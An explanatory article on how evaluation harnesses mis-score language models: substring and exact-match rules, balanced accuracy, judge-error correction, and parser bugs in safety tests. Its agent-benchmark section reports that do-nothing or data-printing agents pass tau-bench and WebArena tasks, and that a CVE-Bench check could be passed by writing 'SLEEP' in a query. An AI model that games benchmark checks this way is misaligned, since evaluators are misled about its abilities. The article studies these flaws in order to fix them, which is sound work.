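# Scoring errors in language model evaluation: false answer matches and the choice between accuracy and balanced accuracy

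## How a test harness turns a model's answer into a score

Researchers test a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by giving it a fixed set of items (a benchmark) and reporting a score, usually the percentage it got right. Software called an evaluation harness runs the items through the model, extracts its answers, marks them and computes the score. One of the most widely used is the Language Model Evaluation Harness, or lm-eval, which the research group EleutherAI maintains.

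The published number therefore depends on the harness as well as on the model. The harness's matching rule may mark a wrong answer correct because it contains the expected words, and the summary figure may be high even when the model does poorly on the rarer of two kinds of item.

Marking is hard because there are many ways to word the same idea. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "Key Problem" and points out that the best automatic tools for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing are the language models under test. Most harnesses avoid the problem by using simple mechanical rules, which work well on some replies and badly on others.

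### One question, step by step

Suppose a test file contains the question "Which river flows through Cairo?" and the reference answer "Nile". The harness first puts the question into a template, such as "Question:" followed by the question, with "Answer:" on a new line.

The template alone can greatly change a score. Biderman and colleagues ran GPT-NeoX-20B, an older open model, on a set of easy science questions called ARC-Easy. It scored 72.4% when the harness compared the likelihoods of the full answer texts, and 26.5%, close to guessing, when the prompt listed lettered options and the harness compared the letters. They attributed such near-chance results to the model's failure to follow the format. Newer models seem less sensitive to these choices on tests with a simple setup. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, varied the prompt and the sampling settings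 for OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that was not statistically significant on so small a test.

Next the model generates text. EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference* lists the settings that control this step: the temperature (how random the sampling is), a maximum length, and stop strings, which end the reply as soon as they appear. A sample task in EleutherAI's *Custom Metrics and Filters* stops at the first line break. This works if a model replies "The Nile." at once, but if it spends the first line reasoning, the harness cuts off everything after that line, including the answer. Replies can also be damaged before they reach the harness. Epoch AI compared companies that host open models and found that some returned empty or cut-off text. In that comparison, it retried failed calls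 up to three times and then counted them as failed items.

For multiple-choice questions, a harness can pick the option to which the model assigns the highest probability instead of reading an answer from generated text. Many commercial interfaces do not provide those probabilities, so evaluators often have only the generated text.

The harness then has to find the answer in that text. In lm-eval a "filter" does this, typically with a regular expression (a search pattern). One example in EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics* looks for "The answer is" and keeps the single word that follows. Given the reply "The answer is the Nile", that pattern would keep "the". EleutherAI's *Common Pitfalls* tells users with surprising scores to check whether the filter fits their model's output format. Users can also run a strict and a lenient filter on the same replies and get a separate score from each, as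 EleutherAI's *Filters* explains. A large gap between the two scores suggests that formatting accounts for part of the result. Biderman and colleagues point out that without the extraction code or the raw replies, an outsider cannot tell a model that ignored the format from one that did not know the answer.

Evaluators must also decide how to handle replies from which the filter extracts nothing. Many count them as wrong, while others drop them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, collected five replies per question from each of two models and kept each model's first well-formed reply. Fiedler dropped questions for which neither model produced a well-formed reply, which cut the mathematics set from 1,351 questions to 1,290.

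Before comparing the extracted answer with the reference, the harness usually normalises both by removing differences that should not matter. The convention goes back at least to *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension test whose metrics ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and which accepts any of several reference answers. *BOS Summary* (2026) follows much the same procedure, with lowercasing and the removal of repeated spaces. Both "The Nile." and "Nile" become "nile".

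The matcher is the rule that decides whether the reply and the reference agree. Exact match requires the two strings to be identical after normalisation, so it can mark people wrong even when they know the answer. Human answers on SQuAD scored only 77.0%, mostly because they included or left out inessential words. *Quasar* (2017), another question-answering dataset, reports that its human testers lost credit for entering "0" where the reference was "zero". A less strict matcher, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). For the reply "Nile River" and the reference "Nile", P = 1/2 and R = 1, so F1 is 2/3.

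A substring check is even less strict, because it accepts a reply if the reference answer appears anywhere in it. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides one, called includes(), in its harness, Inspect. The source code, printed in UK AISI's *Custom Scorers*, converts both texts to lower case, searches the reply for the reference answer, and returns "correct" if it finds a match. Inspect also has a match() rule, which by default looks for the reference answer only at the end of the reply. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* describes a numeric mode for match() that strips currency symbols and thousands separators before comparing.

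Four invented replies to the Cairo question show where exact match and a substring check part ways.

| Reply | Truly correct? | Exact match after normalisation | Substring check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Nile. | yes | correct | correct |
| The Nile River | yes | wrong | correct |
| The Congo, not the Nile | no | wrong | correct |
| A juvenile guess: the Congo | no | wrong | correct |

The last reply passes the substring check because "juvenile" ends in "nile". A false match is a wrong answer that the matcher counts as correct, and a missed match is a correct answer that it counts as wrong. On these four replies, exact match produces one missed match and the substring check produces two false matches. Some benchmarks replace the string rule with a judge, a second language model that reads the reply and labels it, but judges also make both kinds of error.

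The harness's last step is to average the marks. If the model answered each question several times, the harness first reduces those marks to one per question. By default, lm-eval keeps the mark for the first attempt, though users can choose the mean. The harness then averages over questions. The official score for MMLU, a benchmark with 57 subjects, is the average over all questions. Averaging the 57 subject scores instead shifts results by several percentage points, according to Biderman and colleagues. With the mean, lm-eval prints a standard error, which estimates how much the mean would vary if the test had used a different sample of questions. The standard error doesn't account for marking errors, so it can be small even when a lenient matcher has made the score wrong.

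### Bugs, bad rules and the wrong metric

People tend to call any misleading score a harness bug. It helps to be stricter, because the remedies have little in common.

Sometimes a harness has a bug, meaning its code does not do what the developers intended. In version 0.4.0 of lm-eval, faulty handling of stop strings sometimes cut replies off too early; EleutherAI's *Releases* records the error and the fix. When a bug like this is found, the code has to be corrected and the test rerun.

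A scoring rule can also work as intended and still accept wrong answers. As documented, includes() searches for the target anywhere in the output, so it accepts "The Congo, not the Nile" when the target is the Nile. Testing the code would not reveal a fault, because the code is right. The mistake was choosing this rule for replies that may mention an answer without giving it. The penalty for "0" in Quasar arose in the same way, except that the rule rejected something true.

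Finally, even when the code works and every answer is marked correctly, the summary metric may not measure what the reader wants to know. An average over all MMLU questions describes performance on a typical question, while an average over subjects describes performance on a typical subject. Both are valid, but it is a mistake to read one as the other. Accuracy on data with imbalanced classes causes the same confusion, with worse consequences.

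### The basic metrics

A matcher accepts or rejects each answer, and each answer is actually either correct or wrong. The four possible combinations make up the confusion matrix.

| | Matcher counts it as correct | Matcher counts it as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer truly correct | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN), a missed match |
| Answer truly wrong | false positive (FP), a false match | true negative (TN) |

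The rates below use the counts in those cells:

- True positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN). This is the recall of the positive class: the share of truly correct answers that the matcher counts as correct. Medical statistics calls it sensitivity.
- True negative rate, TNR = TN / (TN + FP), the recall of the negative class, or specificity.
- False negative rate, FNR = FN / (TP + FN) = 1 − TPR, and false positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN) = 1 − TNR. These are the two error rates.
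- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all items with the right label.
- Balanced accuracy = (TPR + TNR) / 2, the average of the two recalls. With more than two classes, it is the average of all their recalls.

The meaning of "positive" depends on the tool. For a matcher, a positive is an answer counted as correct, so a false positive is a wrong answer that earns credit. For a deception detector, a classifier that tries to pick out lies, a positive is a statement flagged as a lie, so a false positive is an honest statement that gets flagged. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that swapping the two labels just swaps sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy is therefore the same whichever class the researcher calls positive.

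Accuracy and balanced accuracy differ only in how they weight recall on the positive class (TPR) and recall on the negative class (TNR). If π is the prevalence, the share of items that truly belong to the positive class, then accuracy = π·TPR + (1 − π)·TNR. Balanced accuracy sets both weights to one half. The two metrics agree when the classes are equal in size, and the further π moves from one half, the more accuracy depends on recall on the larger class.

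On a test set of 900 honest statements and 100 lies, a detector that always answers "honest" has an accuracy of 0.90. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its recall on honest statements (1) and its recall on lies (0), is only 0.50. The 0.90 is the majority baseline, the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, and an accuracy figure means little without it. A second detector that catches 80 of the lies and wrongly flags 180 of the honest statements scores 0.80 on both measures. Choosing by accuracy would therefore favor the first detector, even though it catches no lies.

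Many detectors give each item a score instead of a yes or no, so someone must set a threshold above which the score counts as "lie". Each threshold gives a TPR and an FPR. Plotting TPR against FPR for every possible threshold produces the ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic), and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the probability that the detector scores a random positive item above a random negative one, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses at random has an expected AUROC of 0.5. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and three honest statements score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest statement, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

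The AUROC does not depend on class sizes, which makes it convenient for imbalanced data, but it measures how well the scores rank items, not how well any particular threshold works. A detector could score every lie above every honest statement, for an AUROC of 1, and still have a balanced accuracy of 0.50 because its threshold is above all the scores.

### How marking errors change a score

Let x be the true share of correct answers that a model gives to N questions. It gives xN correct answers, of which the matcher accepts a fraction TPR, and (1 − x)N wrong ones, of which the matcher accepts a fraction FPR. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the measured score y:

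y = TPR·x + FPR·(1 − x)

Collot and colleagues state this equation for judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship and traces the resulting correction to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. The derivation doesn't depend on what marks the answers, so the equation also holds for a three-line substring check.

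Marking errors can raise or lower a model's measured accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. A model with true accuracy x then has a measured accuracy of y = 0.3 + 0.6x, so a true accuracy of 0.30 is measured as 0.48 and a true accuracy of 0.90 as 0.84. The measured score is too high when true accuracy is below 0.75, because the judge accepts more wrong answers than it rejects right ones, and too low when true accuracy is above 0.75.

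If the matcher's error rates are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR). The gap shrinks, but the ranking stays the same as long as the matcher is better than chance. If the error rates differ between the models, the ranking can be wrong. The following figures are illustrative and assume a TPR of 0.95 for both models.

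| | True score x | FPR | Measured score y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.299 |
| Model B | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.3125 |

Model A is five percentage points more accurate than model B but scores more than one point lower. The order reverses whenever model B's FPR is above about 0.082. A substring check could plausibly produce such a difference in FPR if B writes long replies that mention several candidate answers, because the check is then more likely to match the right one by accident.

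Fiedler's study found a case where judge errors reversed the ranking of two models. He compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice successor to MMLU. Gemma scored higher against the answer key, 0.766 to 0.718. He then gave each model's reasoning, without the final answer letter, to two judge models and asked whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient to reach the correct answer. The raw judge scores put Gemma behind by 0.127 under one judge and by 0.115 under the other. Missed matches caused most of this reversal. The first judge, Mistral Large, rejected about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and about 1% of Qwen's, while its false positive rates for the two models were fairly close, at 0.65 and 0.61.

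A judge that could see the final answer would probably have far lower error rates. Some of the apparent errors may also be lucky answers after poor reasoning, which the judge correctly rejected under its instructions but which count as correct under the answer key. The case therefore shows that a reversal can happen with real models, but not how often it happens in ordinary marking.

Solving the equation for x gives x = (y − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). For the illustrative models, this returns exactly 0.30 and 0.25. In practice, evaluators have to estimate the two rates from replies that people have marked by hand. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge like the one in their example and a measured score of 0.3, evaluators would need about 200 hand-marked replies to get a confidence interval narrower than 0.1. They recommend the correction partly because it stays valid when the share of correct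 answers differs between the hand-marked replies and the test.

That holds only if the error rates carry over from one set of replies to the other, and Fiedler found that they don't always. When he estimated Mistral Large's error rates on Qwen's biology answers and applied them to both models, the corrected gap was −0.330, further from the truth than the raw gap. Using separate rates for each model gave an estimate of −0.002, with an interval from −0.635 to +0.528. For Gemma, the TPR exceeded the FPR by only 0.094, and dividing by such a small number magnifies sampling error. A different estimator, which relies more on the hand-marked replies when the judge is poor, ranked the models correctly but put Gemma's lead at about 0.14, three times its true size.

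## Substring checks in factual questions and agent tasks

Exact match suited question-answering systems that returned a short phrase copied from a document. A chat model asked when Michael Jordan came back to basketball is more likely to reply with a full sentence, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995." If the reference answer is "1995", exact match scores that reply as wrong, while F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, scores it 0.25.

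Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how much credit models were losing in this way. They collected 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that people had typed into Google. This gave them 1,490 distinct question-answer pairs. Two of the researchers marked every pair with the help of a search engine, without knowing which system had written the answer. A third person settled the 202 pairs on which they disagreed.

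InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored 12.6% under exact match and 71.4% under human marking when it answered without examples. With 64 sample questions and answers in its prompt, it scored 33.9% under exact match and 75.8% under human marking. DPR, an older system that extracts its answers from retrieved passages, gained much less, going from 45.9% to 58.8%. Human marking also changed the ranking of the systems. EMDR² led under exact match with 53.2%, but finished behind InstructGPT with examples under human marking. Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation), was only 0.23 between exact match and human marking.

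More than half of the correct answers that exact match rejected differed from a reference answer only in wording. The Jordan reply is one of the listed examples, and a substring check would accept it. The check needs no second model, runs almost instantly and gives the same result every time. All of the later work discussed below uses a substring check in some part of the scoring.

Substring checks still miss many correct answers. The human markers accepted "Jicheng" as a former name of Beijing where the reference answer was "Peking", and they treated "B. R. Ambedkar" and "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" as the same man. Searching the reply for the reference string would miss both matches.

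### How wrong replies pass

What a substring check costs is false matches. The table gives an invented example of each common cause.

| Cause | Question | Reference answer | Wrong reply that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference inside a longer word | How many provinces does Canada have? | ten | People often say thirteen. |
| Number inside another number | How many moons does Mars have? | 2 | 12 |
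| Negation | Which is the largest planet? | Jupiter | Saturn, not Jupiter |
| Several answers listed | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra | Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra |
| Right name in a wrong claim | Who was born first, Hume or Kant? | Hume | Kant was born before Hume. |
| Reply inside the reference | Which country's capital is Port Moresby? | Papua New Guinea | Guinea |

Short reference answers are the most likely to turn up inside other words and numbers. "Ten" occurs in "often", "written" and "attention", while "Papua New Guinea" will hardly ever appear by accident. Normalisation creates a further problem for numbers. If the harness deletes all punctuation before comparing, the reference "3.97 degrees" becomes "397 degrees". A reply of "39.7 degrees", which is ten times too large, also becomes "397 degrees" and is marked correct. The same check rejects "about 3.99 degrees",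 which Kamalloo and colleagues were willing to accept as equivalent to 3.97.

Negation can also be part of a word, so "non-refundable" contains "refundable" and "illegal" contains "legal". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes negation in a checklist for people who build tests of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to complete a task. The checklist also covers whether a substring check is robust against an agent that lists every possible answer, and whether reference answers are complex enough to prevent guessing. Two of the ten benchmarks assessed in the paper use substring checks, and both failed on all three points. The paper reports experiments on listing and on trivial answers, described below, but gives no figure for how often negation causes a false match.

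How to score an answer that lists several options is partly a matter of opinion. A reader might give some credit to "Sydney, Melbourne or Canberra" as an honest statement of doubt, but a substring check gives it the same full credit as "Canberra" alone.

The Hume example is harder to fix because the reply contains the name as a separate word. The error is in the relation between the two names, which a string search does not check. Questions that offer a choice are especially prone to false matches, because any reply that begins by repeating "Hume or Kant" contains the reference answer, whichever philosopher it then picks.

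Lists of accepted answers add to the risk, since each entry is another string that a wrong response might contain. Many benchmarks collect these lists automatically, and some entries are junk. *BARREL* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) prints the list for a question about which 1964 film musical George Cukor directed. It includes the correct answer, "my fair lady", but also "enry iggins", "i m ordinary man" and "why can t english 3f", which look like mangled song titles and a character's name.

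The Guinea reply passes only if the harness also runs a reverse check, which accepts any reply that occurs inside a reference answer. This check is meant to accept correct replies that are shorter than the reference, such as "citizens" for "ordinary citizens", a pair that Kamalloo and colleagues counted as equivalent. But it accepts any fragment of the reference, right or wrong. If the reference is "Nigeria", the reply "Niger" passes. With the list for the Cukor question, "English" and "man" would both pass as the name of a film musical. An empty string counts as part of every string, so a harness with a reverse check has to reject empty replies separately or it will mark them all correct.

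### Why long replies gain most

Under a substring check, adding text to a reply can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse, because the reply passes once the reference answer has appeared. A model that gives background, considers alternatives or hedges therefore gets more chances to match than one that answers in two words.

The more names or numbers a wrong reply mentions, the more likely it is to match the reference by accident. If each of k mentions independently has a 2% chance of matching, the chance of a false match is 1 − 0.98^k, which is 2% for one mention, 18% for ten and 45% for thirty. The 2% is made up, and in practice the chances would be higher because the other names in a reply about Australian cities are far from random.

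The reverse check, which looks for the reply inside the reference answer, favors short replies, because cutting text from a reply can only help it match. A harness that searches in both directions therefore favors very long and very short replies over those in between.

Kamalloo and colleagues saw long replies gain in a related setting, with models doing the marking instead of a string rule. When InstructGPT answered without examples, it tended to write long statements with extra information. Human markers gave these answers a score of 71.4%, compared with 75.8% for the version with examples. Both model markers reversed that order. BEM, a classifier trained on human judgements of whether two answers are equivalent, scored the version without examples at 63.5% and the version with examples at 59.5%. InstructGPT itself, used as a judge, scored them at 77.1% and 67.8%.

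The researchers found that 47 of the 86 long-form answers that people had marked wrong contained claims unsupported by the evidence. InstructGPT as judge accepted 30 of those 47, BEM accepted 18 and GPT-4 accepted 9. These judges received the question, the reference answer and the whole reply. A substring check uses only the matching characters, so unsupported claims elsewhere in the reply do not affect its verdict.

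Some researchers reduce false matches by searching only part of the reply. Yang and colleagues ask the model to put its final answer in a marked box and check only that text. This excludes the chain of reasoning, in which a model may name and reject many candidate answers. It doesn't help when the final answer is itself several sentences long.

### Rescoring 35,821 questions

In *Beyond Math and Code*, Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) directly measure how much the reverse check can change a comparison between models. Their training method, CorVer, teaches a model to answer factual questions from memory. It rewards each sentence according to how often the two things the sentence connects occur near each other in Wikipedia, and it also rewards a correct final answer. The closest rival, FSPO, uses a separate model to check each sentence against evidence.

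On most of their benchmarks, the researchers normalised the final answer and accepted it if it contained a reference answer or, in a reverse check, if a reference answer contained it. Empty answers and plain refusals scored zero. They then removed the reverse check and rescored the same answers for one small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on all 35,821 questions in three factual benchmarks, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA. The accuracies below are macro accuracies, meaning that each benchmark counts equally whatever its size.

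| Version of the model | Matches that only the reverse check accepted | Accuracy with both checks | Accuracy without the reverse check | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 457 | 37.68% | 36.20% | −1.48 |
| Trained with FSPO | 432 | 40.60% | 39.36% | −1.24 |
| Trained with CorVer | 132 | 45.98% | 45.67% | −0.31 |

CorVer's lead over FSPO grew from 5.38 to 6.31 points, and its lead over the original model grew from 8.30 to 9.47. The reverse check had been giving the two weaker versions more than three times as many extra matches as CorVer, which made both leads look smaller.

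The reverse check accepted 1,021 answers that the forward check did not. Some of them must have been correct short forms like "citizens", but Fan and colleagues don't report how many. The falls in score therefore show how much the result depends on the rule, but not how many matches were false.

They also do not explain why CorVer had so few reverse matches. A plausible reason is that its answers are long. The two complete CorVer responses they print, both from a larger Llama model, give their final answers in full sentences. One of them answers a question whose reference answer is "1975" with "The Philadelphia Flyers last won the Stanley Cup in 1975" and then repeats the fact in different words. A sentence like that can easily contain the reference but would almost never fit inside it. If the small model's answers are similar, removing the reverse check takes away an advantage of short answers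 but leaves the advantage of long ones. The one-way score would then unfairly favour CorVer, and its wider lead might be partly an artefact.

In a second test relevant to this worry, the researchers drew 100 questions from each of the three benchmarks. A judge model from the GLM family then decided whether each version's answer was correct in meaning, for a total of 900 answers, 300 per version.

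| Version of the model | Original substring rule, both directions | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.00% | 44.00% |
| Trained with FSPO | 47.00% | 47.33% |
| Trained with CorVer | 52.33% | 54.33% |

CorVer scored two points higher under the judge than under the substring rule, a difference of six answers out of 300. If false matches on long answers had inflated its substring score, the judge's score should have been lower. On this sample, CorVer led FSPO by 5.33 points under the substring rule, close to its 5.38-point lead on the full set, and by 7.00 points under the judge.

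That supports the ranking but shows little about the substring rule's errors, because each row gives only a net change. FSPO's score rose by a single answer, which could mean that the rule missed one correct answer and made no other error, or that it missed twenty and wrongly accepted nineteen. The judge may also favor long answers, as the judges of 2023 did, and Fan and colleagues report no check of its verdicts against human ones. The sample is also small. If the two scores are treated as independent, the gap between CorVer and FSPO has a standard error of about four points, though the true figure is probably smaller because both versions answered the same questions.

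Together, the two tests make it unlikely that the matcher created CorVer's lead on this model. But they cover only one of the study's six models, and the researchers trained each version only once, so chance differences between training runs could also have affected the results.

Smaller differences between methods are less reliable. Fan and colleagues compared CorVer with four rival methods on four models and five benchmarks, and CorVer scored highest in 17 of the 20 combinations. FSPO beat it in the other three by 0.39, 0.19 and 0.08 points, all on benchmarks that use the two-way substring rule. Removing the reverse check changed the gap between CorVer and FSPO by 0.93 points on the small Llama model, so a slightly different rule could have reversed a difference of less than half a point.

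### Two markers that agree with people equally often

Researchers often defend a substring check by comparing it with human marking. Yang and colleagues did so for BARREL, a method that trains reasoning models to admit when they don't know something. They had people mark 100 randomly chosen answers from their three benchmarks, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SciQ, a set of science questions. String matching agreed with the human marks on 88 of the 100. GPT-3.5-Turbo, told to judge using only the list of correct answers, also agreed on 88. They concluded that the two methods were comparable and used string matching for their main results.

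That choice is sensible on cost alone, and checking at all is better than what many studies do. But the two markers may have made different sets of 12 mistakes, or even different kinds of mistakes. Suppose that 40 of the 100 answers were truly correct. Here are three ways a marker could reach 88% agreement.

| | False matches | Missed matches | Agreement with people | Score it gives the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
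| Marker A | 12 | 0 | 88% | 52% |
| Marker B | 6 | 6 | 88% | 40% |
| Marker C | 0 | 12 | 88% | 28% |

Markers A and C agree with people equally often, but their scores are 24 points apart. Marker B gives the right score only because its errors cancel, and they may not cancel on another model. Longer answers would probably lead to more false matches, and more unusual names would lead to more missed matches. Yang and colleagues report only the overall agreement, so readers can't tell which of these markers string matching and GPT-3.5-Turbo resemble.

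The direction of the search also matters here. In the main text of *BARREL*, an answer is correct if it appears in any of the accepted answers. This reverse check should falsely match fragments and miss correct answers with extra words, such as "the film My Fair Lady". The formula in the appendix could mean either direction. If the harness actually searched the answer for the reference, it should instead falsely match some answers with extra words and miss correct answers that are shorter than the reference.

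The 88% is also a rough estimate because it comes from only 100 answers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 93%, so the two markers could differ by several points in the long run and still tie on this sample.

Marking errors matter more for some of the paper's claims than for others. The main result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is a rise from 39.33% to 61.48% in "reliability", a measure that gives credit for honest refusals. Much of that rise comes from refusals, which don't depend on a match with a reference answer, and marking errors alone are unlikely to explain a 22-point increase. The claim that BARREL also keeps accuracy slightly above that of a simpler training method, at 40.7% against 38.43%, is less secure. With a 12% marking error rate, errors that fall unevenly on the two models could account for a gap of 2.3 points.

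### Agents that pass without doing the task

To get credit on a factual question, a model must at least produce the right string, but some agent benchmarks gave credit without it. Zhu and colleagues tested this by running agents with no ability to do the tasks.

Tau-bench tests whether an agent can serve customers while following a company's rules. It has two sets of tasks, one for an airline and one for a shop. After each conversation, the harness checks whether the company's database is in the correct state. On some tasks, it also runs a substring check for required text in the agent's replies.

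Some requests are deliberately impossible. A customer might ask to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get a refund, and the agent should look up the booking, apply the rules and refuse. The correct final state is then an unchanged database, and no text is required, so an agent that does nothing passes. On other tasks, the required text is trivial, such as "4", or is copied word for word from the database, so an agent can pass by printing the whole database.

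| Task set in tau-bench | Agent that does nothing | Agent that prints all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 38% | 40% |
| Retail | 6.0% | 9.6% |

Zhu and colleagues report two overestimates for tau-bench, 38% and 40%, both on the airline tasks. Each is the success rate of a useless agent that should score zero, so the overestimates are in percentage points. The problem is much smaller on the retail tasks.

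Most of the inflation in these scores, including the 40%, comes from tasks in which the harness had nothing to look for, rather than from listing every possible answer. An agent that prints the database without changing it passes every task that the do-nothing agent passes. The substring check adds only the difference between their scores, 2 points on the airline tasks and 3.6 on the retail tasks.

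Zhu and colleagues call it a flaw that the do-nothing agent passes these tasks, because it never looks up the ticket or interprets a rule. They are clearly right if the benchmark is meant to measure those abilities, as they say it is. The agent also leaves the customer's refund request unanswered. Still, it is arguable whether the agent fails the tasks, since the database ends up exactly as it should and no customer gets a refund that the rules forbid.

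These figures don't show how far the benchmark overrates a real agent. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks, below the 38% scored by the agent that does nothing, but subtracting one score from the other would not measure the GPT-4o agent's undeserved credit. The GPT-4o agent may have refused some impossible requests for the right reasons and wrongly granted others, which the do-nothing agent can never do. Its undeserved credit could be anywhere from nothing to most of its score, and someone would have to read the conversations to separate it from the credit the agent earned.

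To reward consistency, Tau-bench reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on a task in all of k attempts. Ordinary agents score lower as k rises because they sometimes make mistakes. The do-nothing agent behaves the same way every time, so its score stays at 38% for any k and looks better by comparison as k rises.

### The smaller and less certain figure for WebArena

WebArena tests agents on websites modeled on real ones, where they look up information or fill in forms. Its harness uses exact match, substring checks, a language-model judge and checks of the site's final state, depending on the task. Zhu and colleagues report that the harness overestimates agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%.

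The paper doesn't specify whether the overestimate is in percentage points or relative to the score. It adds "in absolute terms" for several other benchmarks, but not for WebArena. If an agent has a reported success rate of 50%, an overestimate of 5.2 points means the true rate is 44.8%, while a relative overestimate of 5.2% means it is about 47.5%. The paper also doesn't tie the range to a particular subset of WebArena's tasks.

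Its explanation of the cause also varies. The introduction cites problems in string matching. The results section cites the lack of protection against listing and a judge whose accuracy nobody had tested, although the paper's assessment table credits WebArena with testing it. The detailed discussion describes two faults. The substring check ignores everything in a reply except the matching text, so an agent can include any amount of irrelevant text. And on tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", the judge accepts an empty reply, so an agent can pass by doing nothing.

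One example in the paper is an error by the judge alone. The task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The agent gave 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which makes 53, and the judge marked it correct. A substring check for "63" would have rejected that answer. The WebArena figure mixes false matches from substring checks with those from a judge in unknown proportions, so it is weak evidence about substring checks alone.

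### A search of a log, and what has been repaired

The same mistake can occur when a harness searches something other than the agent's reply. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can break into websites with known security holes. One attack makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is correct, so the attacker can learn the contents by timing the responses. To detect this attack, the harness looked for the command SLEEP in the database's log. But the command can appear in the log without running, so an agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at 32.5%.

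They corrected this fault while CVE-Bench was still in development, along with another that let agents take a shortcut to a server that was meant to be off limits. They report that their checklist reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points in total. CVE-Bench is the only benchmark they describe repairing. They examined tau-bench and WebArena as they existed at the time of writing, and warn that later revisions may give different results. A score from either benchmark should therefore be reported with the benchmark's version, and the 38% and 40% should not be applied to a later version without running the trivial agents again.

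A trivial agent takes little effort to run; one that returns nothing needs no model and almost no code. Its score serves as a baseline, like the score a classifier gets by always predicting the majority class. Of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, had published anything they could count as a trivial agent's result, which was the score of a search engine.

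## Parsing and keyword errors in safety tests

Safety tests often use the same simple scoring rules as factual tests, so a scoring error can look like a change in the model's safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) describes several such errors in his own code. He tested whether safety scores still hold when a model runs inside a scaffold, software that calls the model several times per question and passes text between the calls.

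He tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model can reason and call simple tools, such as a calculator, before it answers. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's draft. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the results.

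The safety tests consisted of four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias by asking questions about short passages. Some passages don't contain the answer, and for those the correct choice is "unknown". TruthfulQA offers common misconceptions as wrong options. A sycophancy test checks whether the model picks the opinion that suits its user. The fourth combines two sets of requests, XSTest and OR-Bench. The model should refuse some of these requests and answer others that only sound dangerous.

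The study had 60,112 scored evaluations after exclusions. Code scored 80.7% of them by extracting an option letter and comparing it with the answer key. A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled the rest, which all came from XSTest and OR-Bench. 75.9% of direct replies counted as safe, compared with 68.6% under map-reduce and about 75% under each of the other two scaffolds.

### A pronoun read as an option

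Gringras also ran smaller tests of three frameworks for building agents: CrewAI, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK. One test asked two-option factual questions about AI, such as whether the model uses self-attention, a standard component of language models. The scores for CrewAI and the Agents SDK differed by 48 percentage points.

Most of that gap came from the scorer, whose fallback search pattern accepted any capital letter standing alone as a word. When a reply began "I can determine that...", the scorer recorded the pronoun as option I. The questions had no option I, so the reply could not match the answer key even if it went on to give the correct answer. Replies through CrewAI averaged one character, which the scorer read correctly, while replies through the Agents SDK averaged 765 characters. When Gringras limited the pattern to the letters A to E, the gap fell to 15 points. He attributes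 the rest to formatting as well.

This parser penalized long replies, whereas a substring check tends to favor them. The fix leaves a smaller flaw, because "A" is also an English word. A reply that opened "A language model like me..." could still be parsed as option A and marked correct whenever A was the right answer.

The main study's code checked each extracted letter against the benchmark's valid options, which for these questions were only A and B, so it would have rejected an "I". Gringras wrote the framework scorer later, under more time pressure, and left this check out.

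The main code also took the last valid answer marker in a reply, such as "Answer: (A)", instead of the first. This raised one of Llama 4's BBQ scores from 76.7% to 93.0%, because the model tended to reason at length before settling on an answer.

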